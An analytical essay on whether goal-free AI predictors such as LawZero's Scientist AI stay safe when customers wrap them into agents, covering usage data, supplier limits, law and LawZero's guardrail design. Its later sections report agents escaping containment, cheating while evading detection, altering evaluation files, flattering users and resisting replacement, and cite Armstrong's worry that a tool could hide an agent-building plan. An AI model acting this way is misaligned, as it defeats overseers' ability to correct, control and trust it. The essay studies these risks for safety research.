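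Speed matters less in much ordinary business. If the haulage company takes a day to answer an email, removing the clerk saves only five minutes of that day, so by Amdahl's law there is little speed to gain from removing him. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. In a 2019 report on Gwern's reading list, Eric Drexler argued instead that tools for narrow domains would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

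#### Agents as learners

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what to learn from. He cites results on active learning, in which a program selects which examples get labelled. On a simple problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows with 1/ε if they arrive at random, but only with log(1/ε) if the program selects them.

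For instance, a manufacturer might want to know, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails. If it tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer and repeats, ten tests are enough. If it only had records of tests at random temperatures, it would need on the order of a thousand.

Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in recorded human games, which made it a tool in his sense. It then improved from professional level to beyond any human by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that weren't in the records. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool.

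The proof compares the best possible systems. As Gwern notes, it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. A wholesaler can't count on either, and loses money on each exploratory mistake. AlphaGo, by contrast, could lose millions of games for the price of electricity, and the rules of Go determined exactly who had won.

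Many of the actions on Gwern's list also have nothing to do with autonomy as customers experience it. They include choosing which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which stored examples to study next. A developer could use all of these to train a predictor that never takes outside actions, such as sending an email. Gwern would answer that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment, and that controlling more of the layers between them always helps.

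For experiments in the outside world, a predictor can provide much of the benefit by working through a person. It can propose the most informative temperature for the next glue test, and a technician can run it. The manufacturer still needs only ten tests, though it has to wait for the technician each time. Bengio and colleagues have this kind of arrangement in mind when they suggest that Scientist AI could help design experiments. How much the delay matters depends on the field. A chemical reaction may take longer than the technician does, but in software, a program could run thousands of tests before a person had read the first result.

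### When the best advice is to build an agent

Gwern's argument is about what customers prefer. Armstrong, a co-author of the oracle papers, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice might also push customers toward agents. Suppose a customer asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is also one of those resources, and it is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

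A plan can have this effect without mentioning it. It might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong thought a tool with the wrong preferences might even hide this part of the plan.

If the wholesaler asked an honest predictor which arrangement would leave it with more money, the correct answer would be the agent before the restrictions and the clerk once calls cost 20. The predictor would need no goal of its own to give either answer.

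One commenter objected that tools are passive, and that a tool told to do a finite task and stop should not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" makes the tool stop but doesn't limit what the plan contains. The same commenter observed that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. That fairly describes a narrow tool that only finds routes, but a general predictor will assess whatever course of action someone gives it.

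Another commenter thought a tool could make such a proposal only if it could reason about changes to itself. Scientist AI makes its predictions as if it did not exist, so it could hardly recommend itself as an agent, though it could still recommend a different agent.

One critic of Scientist AI has made this objection with a medical example. If a user asks how to cure cancer, the system might return a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. A Predictor that only gives probabilities would not generate that idea, but the text generator that supplies its candidates very likely would, because people often write about it. The Predictor would then have to give a truthful estimate of how likely the idea was to work.

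The customer can ask the predictor for the best plan that involves no new agents. Suppose it gives the plan with an agent a 0.30 chance of success and the best plan without one 0.22 (both numbers are invented). The customer now knows that doing without the agent lowers the chance of success by eight percentage points, and some customers will not accept that. But he can also ask how likely the agent is to cause serious harm. If agents are as dangerous as Bengio and colleagues believe, an accurate predictor should give a worrying answer, which could discourage customers from using agents even when the predictor rates the plan with an agent as more likely to succeed.

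But much of that harm would fall on other people, and the wholesaler counts only the costs it pays itself. If each failed task also cost outsiders 100 and the law made the wholesaler compensate them, the cost of a failure would rise from 50 to 150. The wholesaler would then be left with 44 if it used the agent and 47.30 if it used the person. Liability could therefore change the wholesaler's choice, and so the predictor's advice, without restricting supply.

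The discussion of Armstrong's post also raised a less dramatic possibility, that people would gradually make a tool more of an agent because "each little bit seems like a good idea at the ...". The wholesaler might first let its program look up orders, then draft emails, then send routine ones without approval. Each change would save some labour, and no one would ever have to decide to build an agent.

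### What buyers of model access do

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that laboratories are building agents because their users want them. Its evidence is mostly company announcements, which show what the companies hope to sell. Records of what customers do are more informative, and the fullest come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

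The index divides use into automation, where people hand Claude a task and have little further involvement, and augmentation, where they work with Claude on a task or use it to learn. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of business use through its API, the interface that customers' programs call, and about 50% of use in its chat product, Claude.ai. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found a similar gap in a million records from each service, collected in one week of November 2025. Automation made up three-quarters of API use and 45% of chats.

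Automation in this sense is different from autonomy, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of business customers want agents. Anthropic's example of automation is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which leaves Claude almost nothing to decide. When Anthropic measured how much decision-making users delegated, chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API customers did.

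The method also makes agents hard to detect. API requests are not linked to one another, so Anthropic could examine only single questions and answers. If the wholesaler's task took ten rounds, the sample might include any one of them, and each would look like a brief instruction to choose a command. The record would not show whether a program acted on the answer or a clerk read it.

In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had decreased sharply in API traffic between November and February, while augmentation had risen only slightly. Both can be true if many more records fit neither category. Over the same period, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came to account for a large share of the API sample, and it divides its work into many small calls. Anthropic did not attribute the fall in automation to Claude Code, but measured automation fell while use of a well-known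 agent grew, which is a further reason not to treat the automation share as a measure of agents.

The kinds of work are perhaps better evidence of what businesses want done. In the November sample, office and administrative tasks, including drafting replies to business emails, processing invoices and arranging appointments, made up 13% of API use. By February, the share for sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and writing to them, had at least doubled, as had the share for monitoring markets and proposing trades. A business might want any of these tasks done without supervision, although Claude often produced only a draft or a proposal.

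#### OpenRouter's records

Anthropic's data cover only its own customers. OpenRouter passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, so its records cover much of the market. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. They could not see the text of the requests, but they could tell whether a request used a model's tool-calling features. They report a rise in "agentic inference", in which customers use models with tools, over several steps, as parts of larger automated systems. a16z, the venture capital firm that took part in the study, describes the shift as already visible in production traffic and predicts that companies that build for tool use will win. It invests in such companies, so it is not a neutral observer.

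A count of tool calls can overstate or understate autonomy. A chat service that looks up one fact makes a tool call but has very little autonomy. A home-made scaffold that finds its commands between two markers, like the wholesaler's, may run all night without making a tool call that OpenRouter could record. Anyone trying to detect wrapping of an answer-only service would mostly be looking for scaffolds of this kind.

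Measuring use in tokens also gives agents extra weight. The wholesaler's ten-round errand involved sending 32,500 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a single question. If half of all customers ran one such errand each and the other half asked one question each, the errands would account for 97% of the tokens sent.

OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and enthusiasts who want to choose among many models, and they probably switch and experiment more than the average business. Aubakirova and colleagues consider the platform's traffic representative because it is large and global, but a large sample can still leave out firms that buy directly from one supplier.

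### Demand for answers

Many people want answers for their own sake. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got from conversations with Claude in the chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. The most common result was an explanation, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. All the conversational results together made up about a third. A quarter of personal conversations ended in an explanation and another 22% in a recommendation.

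People also do not always delegate more as they gain experience. The March edition compared people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users. The experienced group gave fewer one-off instructions, worked through tasks with Claude more often and had more success. Anthropic had earlier suggested that sophisticated users would automate more, and took these results as evidence against that idea. But the early users may have differed from later ones from the start, and those whom Claude disappointed had probably left.

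Anthropic has also surveyed about 9,700 people and linked their answers to their use of Claude. One question asked them to describe the economy they hoped AI would bring about in ten years. Over half hoped to work with AI on things that mattered to them, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people must have wanted both, which suggests that the same customer may buy advice for one task and autonomy for the next. The respondents were regular users of Claude, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

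A pure predictor would serve only part of the demand for answers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative role-play was unexpectedly popular on OpenRouter. Those customers have no use for an agent that sends emails, but they want fiction, which a predictor trained to say what is true would serve badly. The same problem affects part of the demand that Anthropic measured. Scientist AI could supply explanations, but someone who wants a finished report or a recipe needs a system that writes.

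### The effect of the product on the customer

The June data also allow a rough comparison between a service that mainly answers and one that acts. Anthropic rated the autonomy that users gave Claude from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and averaged 0.37 points higher across all conversations. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. To produce a blog post or article, a typical conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

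Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, so the choice of model does not explain the whole difference. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the underlying model. If that is right, customers would use less autonomy if a supplier offered only a chat window, even with the same model.

People choose their product, though, and those who want to hand over a whole task will tend to open Claude Code. If Anthropic withdrew it, some of them might settle for working through the task in conversation, as in 13 rounds of discussion about a blog post. Others would write a scaffold to make a model act as an agent. We can't tell from the data how many would do so, because nobody in the sample had to make that choice. The customers of Anthropic and OpenRouter could all buy a complete agent, and many of the models they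 used had already learned to operate tools. They had little reason to wrap a predictor, so we couldn't use a low rate of wrapping among them to predict what customers would do if only predictors were on sale.

A supplier could come closer to an answer by withdrawing its agents and tool-calling features from a random group of business customers for several months. It could then compare their spending, call patterns and the work they got done with those of customers who kept the features. It would also have to ask what they bought from other suppliers, since a customer who switched to a rival's agent would otherwise look like one who had lost interest in autonomy. This would only measure the effect of one supplier withholding agents. If all suppliers did, customers could not switch so easily, and more of them might build their own.

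## What a supplier can do to limit wrapping

A supplier that stopped selling agents would still be selling the answers that customers use to build their own. To prevent this, the supplier first has to detect it, and a single call seldom reveals much. A clerk could have typed the question that the wholesaler's program sends about how likely the firm is to get a delivery date if somebody emails the haulage company. The supplier might receive the same calls if the function `run` only displayed each email for a clerk to send.

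A supplier therefore has to look for evidence of an agent in the pattern of calls over time, and even that pattern is ambiguous. The supplier can make loops harder for everyone to run, or try to find out more about its customers and what they are doing.

### Narrower answers

A supplier can return a number instead of text, which forces the customer to use the scoring loop and a second model to propose actions. If that model proposes 12 actions per round, a ten-round task takes 120 calls to the predictor instead of ten. This makes agents more expensive to run, but customers can still build them.

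Honest customers lose more, because a bare number can't replace the explanations and reports that many of them want.

The supplier could also round its probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points, but this would hurt people who care about small risks more than it would hinder a scaffold that needs only rough comparisons. Two actions with the same rounded score differ by at most ten points, so a scaffold that picks either one loses little on that step. The best of the wholesaler's three candidate steps would still score highest. However, a doctor comparing two drugs with a 2% and a 4% risk of a serious side effect would see zero for both.

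A stricter supplier might refuse any question about whether an action would achieve a goal. That would stop the scoring loop, but it would also turn away a manager who wants to compare three options before choosing one herself.

### Limits on volume, speed and price

A cap of 300 calls a day would stop a busy coding agent without affecting most people. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Under that cap, the wholesaler could still finish 30 errands a day with a model that returns text, but only two with a probability-only predictor, so a cap works much better when combined with narrow output.

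A cap on queries would hinder many of the best uses of a predictor, which come in bulk. A research group may want to score 50,000 molecules, or an insurer a year's worth of claims. A deliberate delay would suit these customers better. If the supplier held back every answer for an hour, the researchers could submit all 50,000 molecules at once and have the scores an hour later. An agent loop has to wait for each answer before it can ask the next question, so 25 rounds would take 25 hours. But a delay would also make conversation impossible, and it would barely slow an agent that already spends most of its time waiting for haulage companies to reply.

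Higher prices per call also mainly affect agents, though customers may pay them if the agent saves enough labour. Axios cites a report in The Information that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their full-year AI budgets by May 2026, which suggests that large bills do not always make firms cut back before they use up their budgets.

#### Anthropic's limits on outside scaffolds

In 2026, Anthropic tried to make customers pay more to run agents in third-party scaffolds. It sells Claude by the token through its API and by monthly subscription with usage limits. Many users of the agent OpenClaw had connected it to a subscription, which cost them far less than paying by the token. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic officially bans using subscription authentication for third-party Claude use* reports that in February, Anthropic's published terms barred outside products from using subscription logins and required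 their developers to use an API key.

Enforcement began on 4 April. Subscribers then had to pay separately to use OpenClaw with Claude, and The Next Web (2026) reported that costs rose by up to 50 times for thousands of users. OpenClaw's creator, by then at OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. An analyst who relied on the agent every day wrote in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* that it would have cost him $25 to $50 a day, which he found unacceptable. Anthropic told him by email that its capacity was limited and that its core products took priority.

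Anthropic soon retreated, and in May it offered subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside agents (VentureBeat, *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*, 2026). Some users replied that they were leaving for Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. On 15 June Anthropic paused the plan for separate credits. Outside apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits at that point, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). An update of 7 October gave subscribers on several plans monthly API credits, which they can spend on running agents.

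The motive was mainly cost. Anthropic never stopped anyone from running the same agent with an API key, and it left its own agent, Claude Code, on the subscription. Competition may also have been a motive, because the rule gave Claude Code an advantage over outside scaffolds. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still says the plans' limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without notice. A company that sold only predictors would probably face similar complaints if it raised the price of running agents, and it would have no agent of its own to offer instead.

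### Approval, contracts and identity checks

OpenAI reviewed applications in the early GPT-3 period and presented the review as a safety measure. Such a review requires the applicant to describe what the program does with the answers, which the supplier can't see from a single call. The supplier can then approve a scaffold on condition that an employee confirms every email.

The condition is hard to enforce after approval. Reid and colleagues place approval checkpoints in the harness, which belongs to the customer. The customer can remove a checkpoint without the supplier seeing any change in the software. OpenAI's review also did not cover experiments, and natbot appeared while the rule was in force.

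Reviews also become expensive as a service grows. If each takes two hours, one reviewer can handle about 1,000 applications a year, and 100,000 applications would require about a hundred reviewers. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021. A year later, according to the change log of its usage policies, it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and switched to automated and manual checks for violations. A small supplier of predictors with a few hundred customers could afford to keep reviewing applications.

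A supplier can use a contract to forbid autonomous use, require human approval of certain actions or secure the right to inspect the customer's software, although the contract doesn't change the loop itself. Contracts have the most influence over firms with a reputation and assets to lose. The terms are hard to word, because a clause against "automated use" would also forbid a harmless program that requests the same forecast every Monday. To prove a breach, the supplier also needs evidence of what happened on the customer's side.

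Identity checks support the other measures by letting a supplier link several accounts to one customer, apply a single cap to all of them, and keep out anyone it has already banned. But honest customers give up some privacy, and small buyers may lack the required documents. The checks are weakest when users go through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for instance, passes on requests from many developers, and a supplier that knows only OpenRouter's identity has to rely on it to know who those developers are.

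### Monitoring sequences of calls

The supplier of a stateless service can look for signs of wrapping in the queries it receives. The loop has to resend its history, so each query repeats most of the previous one and adds a new result. If the results arrive within seconds and the calls continue all night, a program is probably choosing the next step. But ordinary chat software also resends the conversation, and an agent that waits for a clerk's approval can send queries as slowly as a person typing them. Monitoring can show that a customer is probably running an agent, but not what `run` does with the answers.

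Detecting an agent also doesn't show that it is dangerous. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 customers, of whom 30,000 wrap its predictor for ordinary reasons and ten do so to cause serious harm. A perfect detector of loops would flag 30,010 accounts, and only about one in 3,000 of them would belong to a malicious customer. To prevent autonomy in general, the supplier would have to turn away all of them, about 30% of its customers. It could pick out the ten malicious customers only by judging what the questions are about, as it would under LawZero's proposed harm threshold.

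Monitoring also requires the supplier to keep and examine what customers send, including drafts, contracts and medical details. Some businesses buy a promise that the supplier won't retain their data, which Anthropic offers to some organisations. Such a promise makes it harder to reconstruct a sequence of calls afterwards. Each supplier also sees only the calls it receives, while a scaffold may query models from several suppliers during one task.

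### Refusing service

As a last resort, a supplier can cut a customer off. In August 2026 OpenAI set out to do this to Cursor, a popular code editor with built-in agents that lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It would provide no new models in the meantime.

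OpenAI said it was pulling its models because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI also mentioned a new level of accountability for its coming model, Astra, and said it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure safety at scale. Identity checks do not solve this kind of intermediary problem, since OpenAI had to trust Cursor's new owner with the requests of many developers.

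The refusal would have changed little for most of those developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that they could enter their own OpenAI API key, install OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor, or switch to another company's model. Those using their own key would have lost some features, including background agents and automations, which need the least supervision. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the editor's model traffic. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

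The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

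OpenAI's motives were mixed. It cited contractual and safety reasons, while IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the decision as a competitive move that strengthened Codex. Preventing distillation both holds a customer to its contract and keeps a rival from catching up. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing. OpenAI did not object to agents as such, since it recommended its own to the developers who would have lost access.

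### Rivals and open-weight models

Anthropic's offer to Cursor illustrates a weakness of all these measures. A supplier can withhold only its own model, and a customer who wants an agent will compare the restricted predictor with the alternatives.

In the invented figures for a single task, restrictions made the wrapped agent a worse choice than a person acting on the answers, who left the wholesaler with 52.30. If a rival sells calls at the old price and an agent built on its model succeeds 75% of the time, that agent leaves the wholesaler with 56.50, so the wholesaler switches to the rival and uses an agent anyway. The restriction keeps a person in charge only if the supplier's lead is large enough that the best alternative agent succeeds less than about 72% of the time. Above that level, the supplier loses a customer without reducing the number of agents.

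Rivals can change their terms or agree among themselves to restrict access, but open-weight models are harder to withdraw once people have downloaded them. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A supplier at the frontier can therefore delay agents only for tasks that today's best model can do well enough and the best model of four months ago could not, which probably excludes chasing a crate of brake cables. For the tasks it can affect, the delay is about four months.

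The average lag leaves out some differences between open-weight and closed models. An open-weight model may match a closed one on common tests but be worse at unusual work, and a large one needs expensive hardware or a company to host it. The estimate is also for general-purpose models, and nobody knows how soon an open-weight equivalent of Scientist AI would follow the original. If Scientist AI's judgement were much better than that of ordinary models, LawZero could have a longer lead. But a customer who wants an agent to chase deliveries can use any model that does the job.

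Selling answers can also shorten a supplier's lead over its rivals, because they can train on those answers, as xAI did on OpenAI's. This gives the supplier a reason to limit bulk use even if it doesn't mind customers building agents.

A supplier that restricts wrapping for safety may lose customers to substitutes, which are mostly models trained to act. If a wrapped predictor is safer than such a model, each customer who switches makes the world's agents a little more dangerous on average. The supplier might then do better to allow ordinary wrapping and refuse only the uses it considers dangerous.

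### What the law adds

The law can bind all suppliers at once, but the European Union's AI Act does not ban or license agents as a class. It separates a general-purpose model from the systems that firms build on it. The model's provider must document the model and give those firms enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This includes the kinds of system they can build the model into and the uses the provider accepts, so a seller of predictors could state there that its model isn't meant for agents.

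A firm that adds a scaffold becomes the provider of the resulting AI system, even if it builds the system only for its own use. Wrapping leaves the model unchanged, so the duties that concern the model stay with the supplier. The firm's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. An agent that chases deliveries creates few duties, although the wholesaler would probably have to ensure that the factory's staff know they are corresponding with an AI. If the firm used the same eleven lines to sort job applicants, the Act would class the system as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, the system would have to record its operation and allow people to oversee and stop it.

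If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the Act normally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over documentation. A provider that has clearly ruled out such a change does not have to hand over the documentation. This saves the provider some work, but it does not stop the customer from making the change.

#### Systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on criteria such as its size, number of users, level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

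The presumption applies to a large enough predictor even if it has no goals, and its supplier would have to argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. Low autonomy and a lack of tools would support that argument. But the criteria do not specify whether tools added by customers count, and customers add nearly all the tools an answer-only model uses. A regulator who ignored these tools would underestimate what the model can do in use. If they do count, the supplier has a legal reason to test its predictor inside a scaffold before selling it.

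#### If agents needed a licence

A law that licensed or banned agents themselves would make it much harder for a customer refused by one supplier to buy from another, at least among companies that obey it. Suppliers could also ask customers for a licence before lifting a cap on calls, which would give identity checks a clearer purpose and spare each company from deciding alone which agents to allow.

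Legislators would first have to define an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation systems all plan, act and observe in a loop, so a definition based on the loop alone would cover much existing software. A definition based on the ability of the underlying model would be narrower but would need constant revision as free models improved. Legislators could instead license agents by what they may do without approval, such as moving money or running code on other people's computers. The wholesaler's agent might then need no licence to look up orders and a simple one to send emails.

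Enforcement would face the same difficulty as a supplier's monitoring. In the invented example, the wholesaler gains 11,700 over 1,000 tasks by using an agent instead of a person. If inspectors catch one illegal agent in 20, the fine has to exceed 234,000 for breaking the law to lose money on average. Many firms would comply anyway, since they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. People who run open-weight models at home have none of these, and no supplier sees their calls. To enforce the law against them, a government would have to restrict the release of the models or inspect private computers.

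## Whether an agent built on a goal-free predictor is safer

Some customers will build agents whatever suppliers and governments do, so using a predictor instead of an agent-trained model improves safety only if it makes those agents less dangerous. A predictor may lack the harmful tendencies that agents acquire in training, but the scaffold around it still directs it toward a goal.

### Why agent-trained models misbehave

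In 2026 AI agents escaped containment, cheated on their tasks while trying to avoid detection, and launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio attributes this behavior to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate what people write. People write in pursuit of goals, so the patterns it learns include those goals. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, use tools and behave in ways that human raters approve of. After training, Bengio writes, the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming.

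He explains several kinds of misbehavior in this way. Models flatter users because raters often score pleasing text above true text. Agents with overlapping goals coordinate because communication helps each of them. He suspects that agents resist replacement out of a form of self-preservation. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), he also applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. His example is the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents found out how to change files or programs used to judge whether they had succeeded.

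Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, and he is developing an alternative to the training he criticises. The incidents fit his account, but the models involved had been through every stage of training, so the incidents can't show how much each stage contributed. Part of his explanation also applies to agents that nobody trained to act. He argues that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, which would include a goal that a customer types into a scaffold.

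### How LawZero tries to keep goals out

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, describes how Scientist AI would avoid acquiring goals through imitation or from rewards. One safeguard is to tag training data as facts or "communication acts", which Bengio also expects to improve the Predictor's judgement.

When the data record that someone made a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why they made it. This gives the system practice in estimating what is true, even on subjects where it has only people's statements. The tagging is also meant to prevent imitation. A sentence such as "I must not let them switch me off" becomes evidence about its writer, and training does not reward the Predictor for writing similar text. The paper specifies what the tagging must achieve but does not yet provide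 a finished algorithm for it.

#### Training without rewards for consequences

The other safeguard is consequence-invariance, which means training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who has to predict his team's World Cup result. He could predict a defeat and then play badly to make it come true. To avoid such incentives, the developers would train the Predictor to fit a fixed set of data. They could not choose between saved versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true. They could still add later events, as ordinary records, to the data for a future version.

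Bengio and colleagues define the property mathematically by relabelling future events in ways that leave their prior probabilities unchanged. One of their examples is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor gives a step to the right any probability between 0.25 and 0.75, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter without making an error. To bring it to +10, the predictor would forecast 0.75 whenever the counter was below +10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

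Left and right are otherwise interchangeable in this example, so the definition requires the forecasts at +5 and −5 to add up to 1. The steering predictor forecasts 0.75 at both, which adds up to 1.5 and violates the definition. But the definition allows a predictor that steers the counter toward zero, because its forecasts of 0.25 at +5 and 0.75 at −5 add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also apply the requirement to the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors unrelated to goals.

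#### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

> probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

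The argument that *R* is tiny is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one hypothetical example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each. To let this happen, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

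The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. In a trained model, one mistaken belief could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a Predictor that wrongly considered constant reassurance harmless would approve it for every user. The paper accepts that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argues that it should be rare and that training would not favor it. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but they could not confirm it.

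### The guardrail rule

LawZero puts any agency the system needs in the scaffold, where people can read and audit the code. The scaffold also contains the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate the harm that releasing an answer would cause. It applies this rule:

> Withhold the answer if logit *P*(harm | answer released) − logit *P*(harm | no answer) ≥ *α*

Here logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, and *α* is a threshold set by the designers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to an event the designers marked as harmful, and the scaffold returns "no prediction".

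The example gives no baseline for the harm without an answer. The table supplies invented baselines and sets *α* at 0.5.

| Case | Harm if no answer | Harm if answered | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 1% | 30% | 3.75 | withheld |
| Rare hazard | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.30 | withheld |
| Email to the haulage company | 0.100% | 0.101% | 0.01 | released |
| Harm already likely | 30% | 35% | 0.23 | released |

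The rule tends to block answers that multiply a small risk, but it allows larger absolute increases when the risk is already large. The answer in the bottom row adds five percentage points of risk and passes, while the rare hazard adds less than a tenth of a point and does not. If customers can already get dangerous help from an open-weight model, the baseline risk is higher and the guardrail will release more answers. Designers could compensate with a lower threshold, but the guardrail would then refuse more harmless questions.

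Answers that each pass a safety check can still add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose a scaffold sends 300 questions in one run, and each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.04, below even a strict threshold of 0.05. If the increases simply add up, a risk of one in a million grows to about 14%. Bengio and colleagues note that checking each answer separately does not ensure that the whole sequence is safe. They suggest dividing a total allowance among the answers. If the total for the run were 0.5, each answer could raise the log-odds by about 0.0017. But the supplier can apply such an allowance only if it knows which questions belong to the same run.

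The rule also assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice. That is usually true for questions about toxins, but an agent that stops halfway through a task can do damage. The paper says a guardrail for actions would need a conservative default action.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem covers hidden goals in a single Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to trick the system, and interactions between several Predictors. Its standard of safety is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it does not cover hazards that cannot be inferred from those data. Bengio and colleagues also exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds. They state that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and leave a safety case for such systems to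 future work. The proof therefore does not cover an agent built on the Predictor, even if all its assumptions hold.

The paper answers several objections, including the worry that a model's answers may not reveal what it has learned internally. Scientist AI's Explainer component proposes reasons in ordinary language, and its Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Training penalises a set of reasons that looks plausible but doesn't support the conclusion. The researchers concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

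Another objection is that competitive AI has to search, experiment and use tools, so a purely passive system would lose to agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or a person can do these things while the Predictor stays neutral. Tools are acceptable if they make a prediction more accurate. Training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the incentives that the design removes. A customer with answer-only access can't retrain the Predictor, so building an agent around it leaves it as LawZero trained it, but someone who had downloaded its parameters could retrain it to act.

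### What an agent could inherit from its predictor

The best argument that a wrapped predictor stays fairly safe is that its goal is written outside the model. The wholesaler's goal is in the first line of its code. If an employee changes that line from getting a delivery date to cancelling the order, the next question to the model contains the new goal, and nothing in an ideal predictor favors the old one. An auditor can read the whole scaffold. An agent-trained model in the same scaffold would also have goals from its training, which nobody could find by reading the code.

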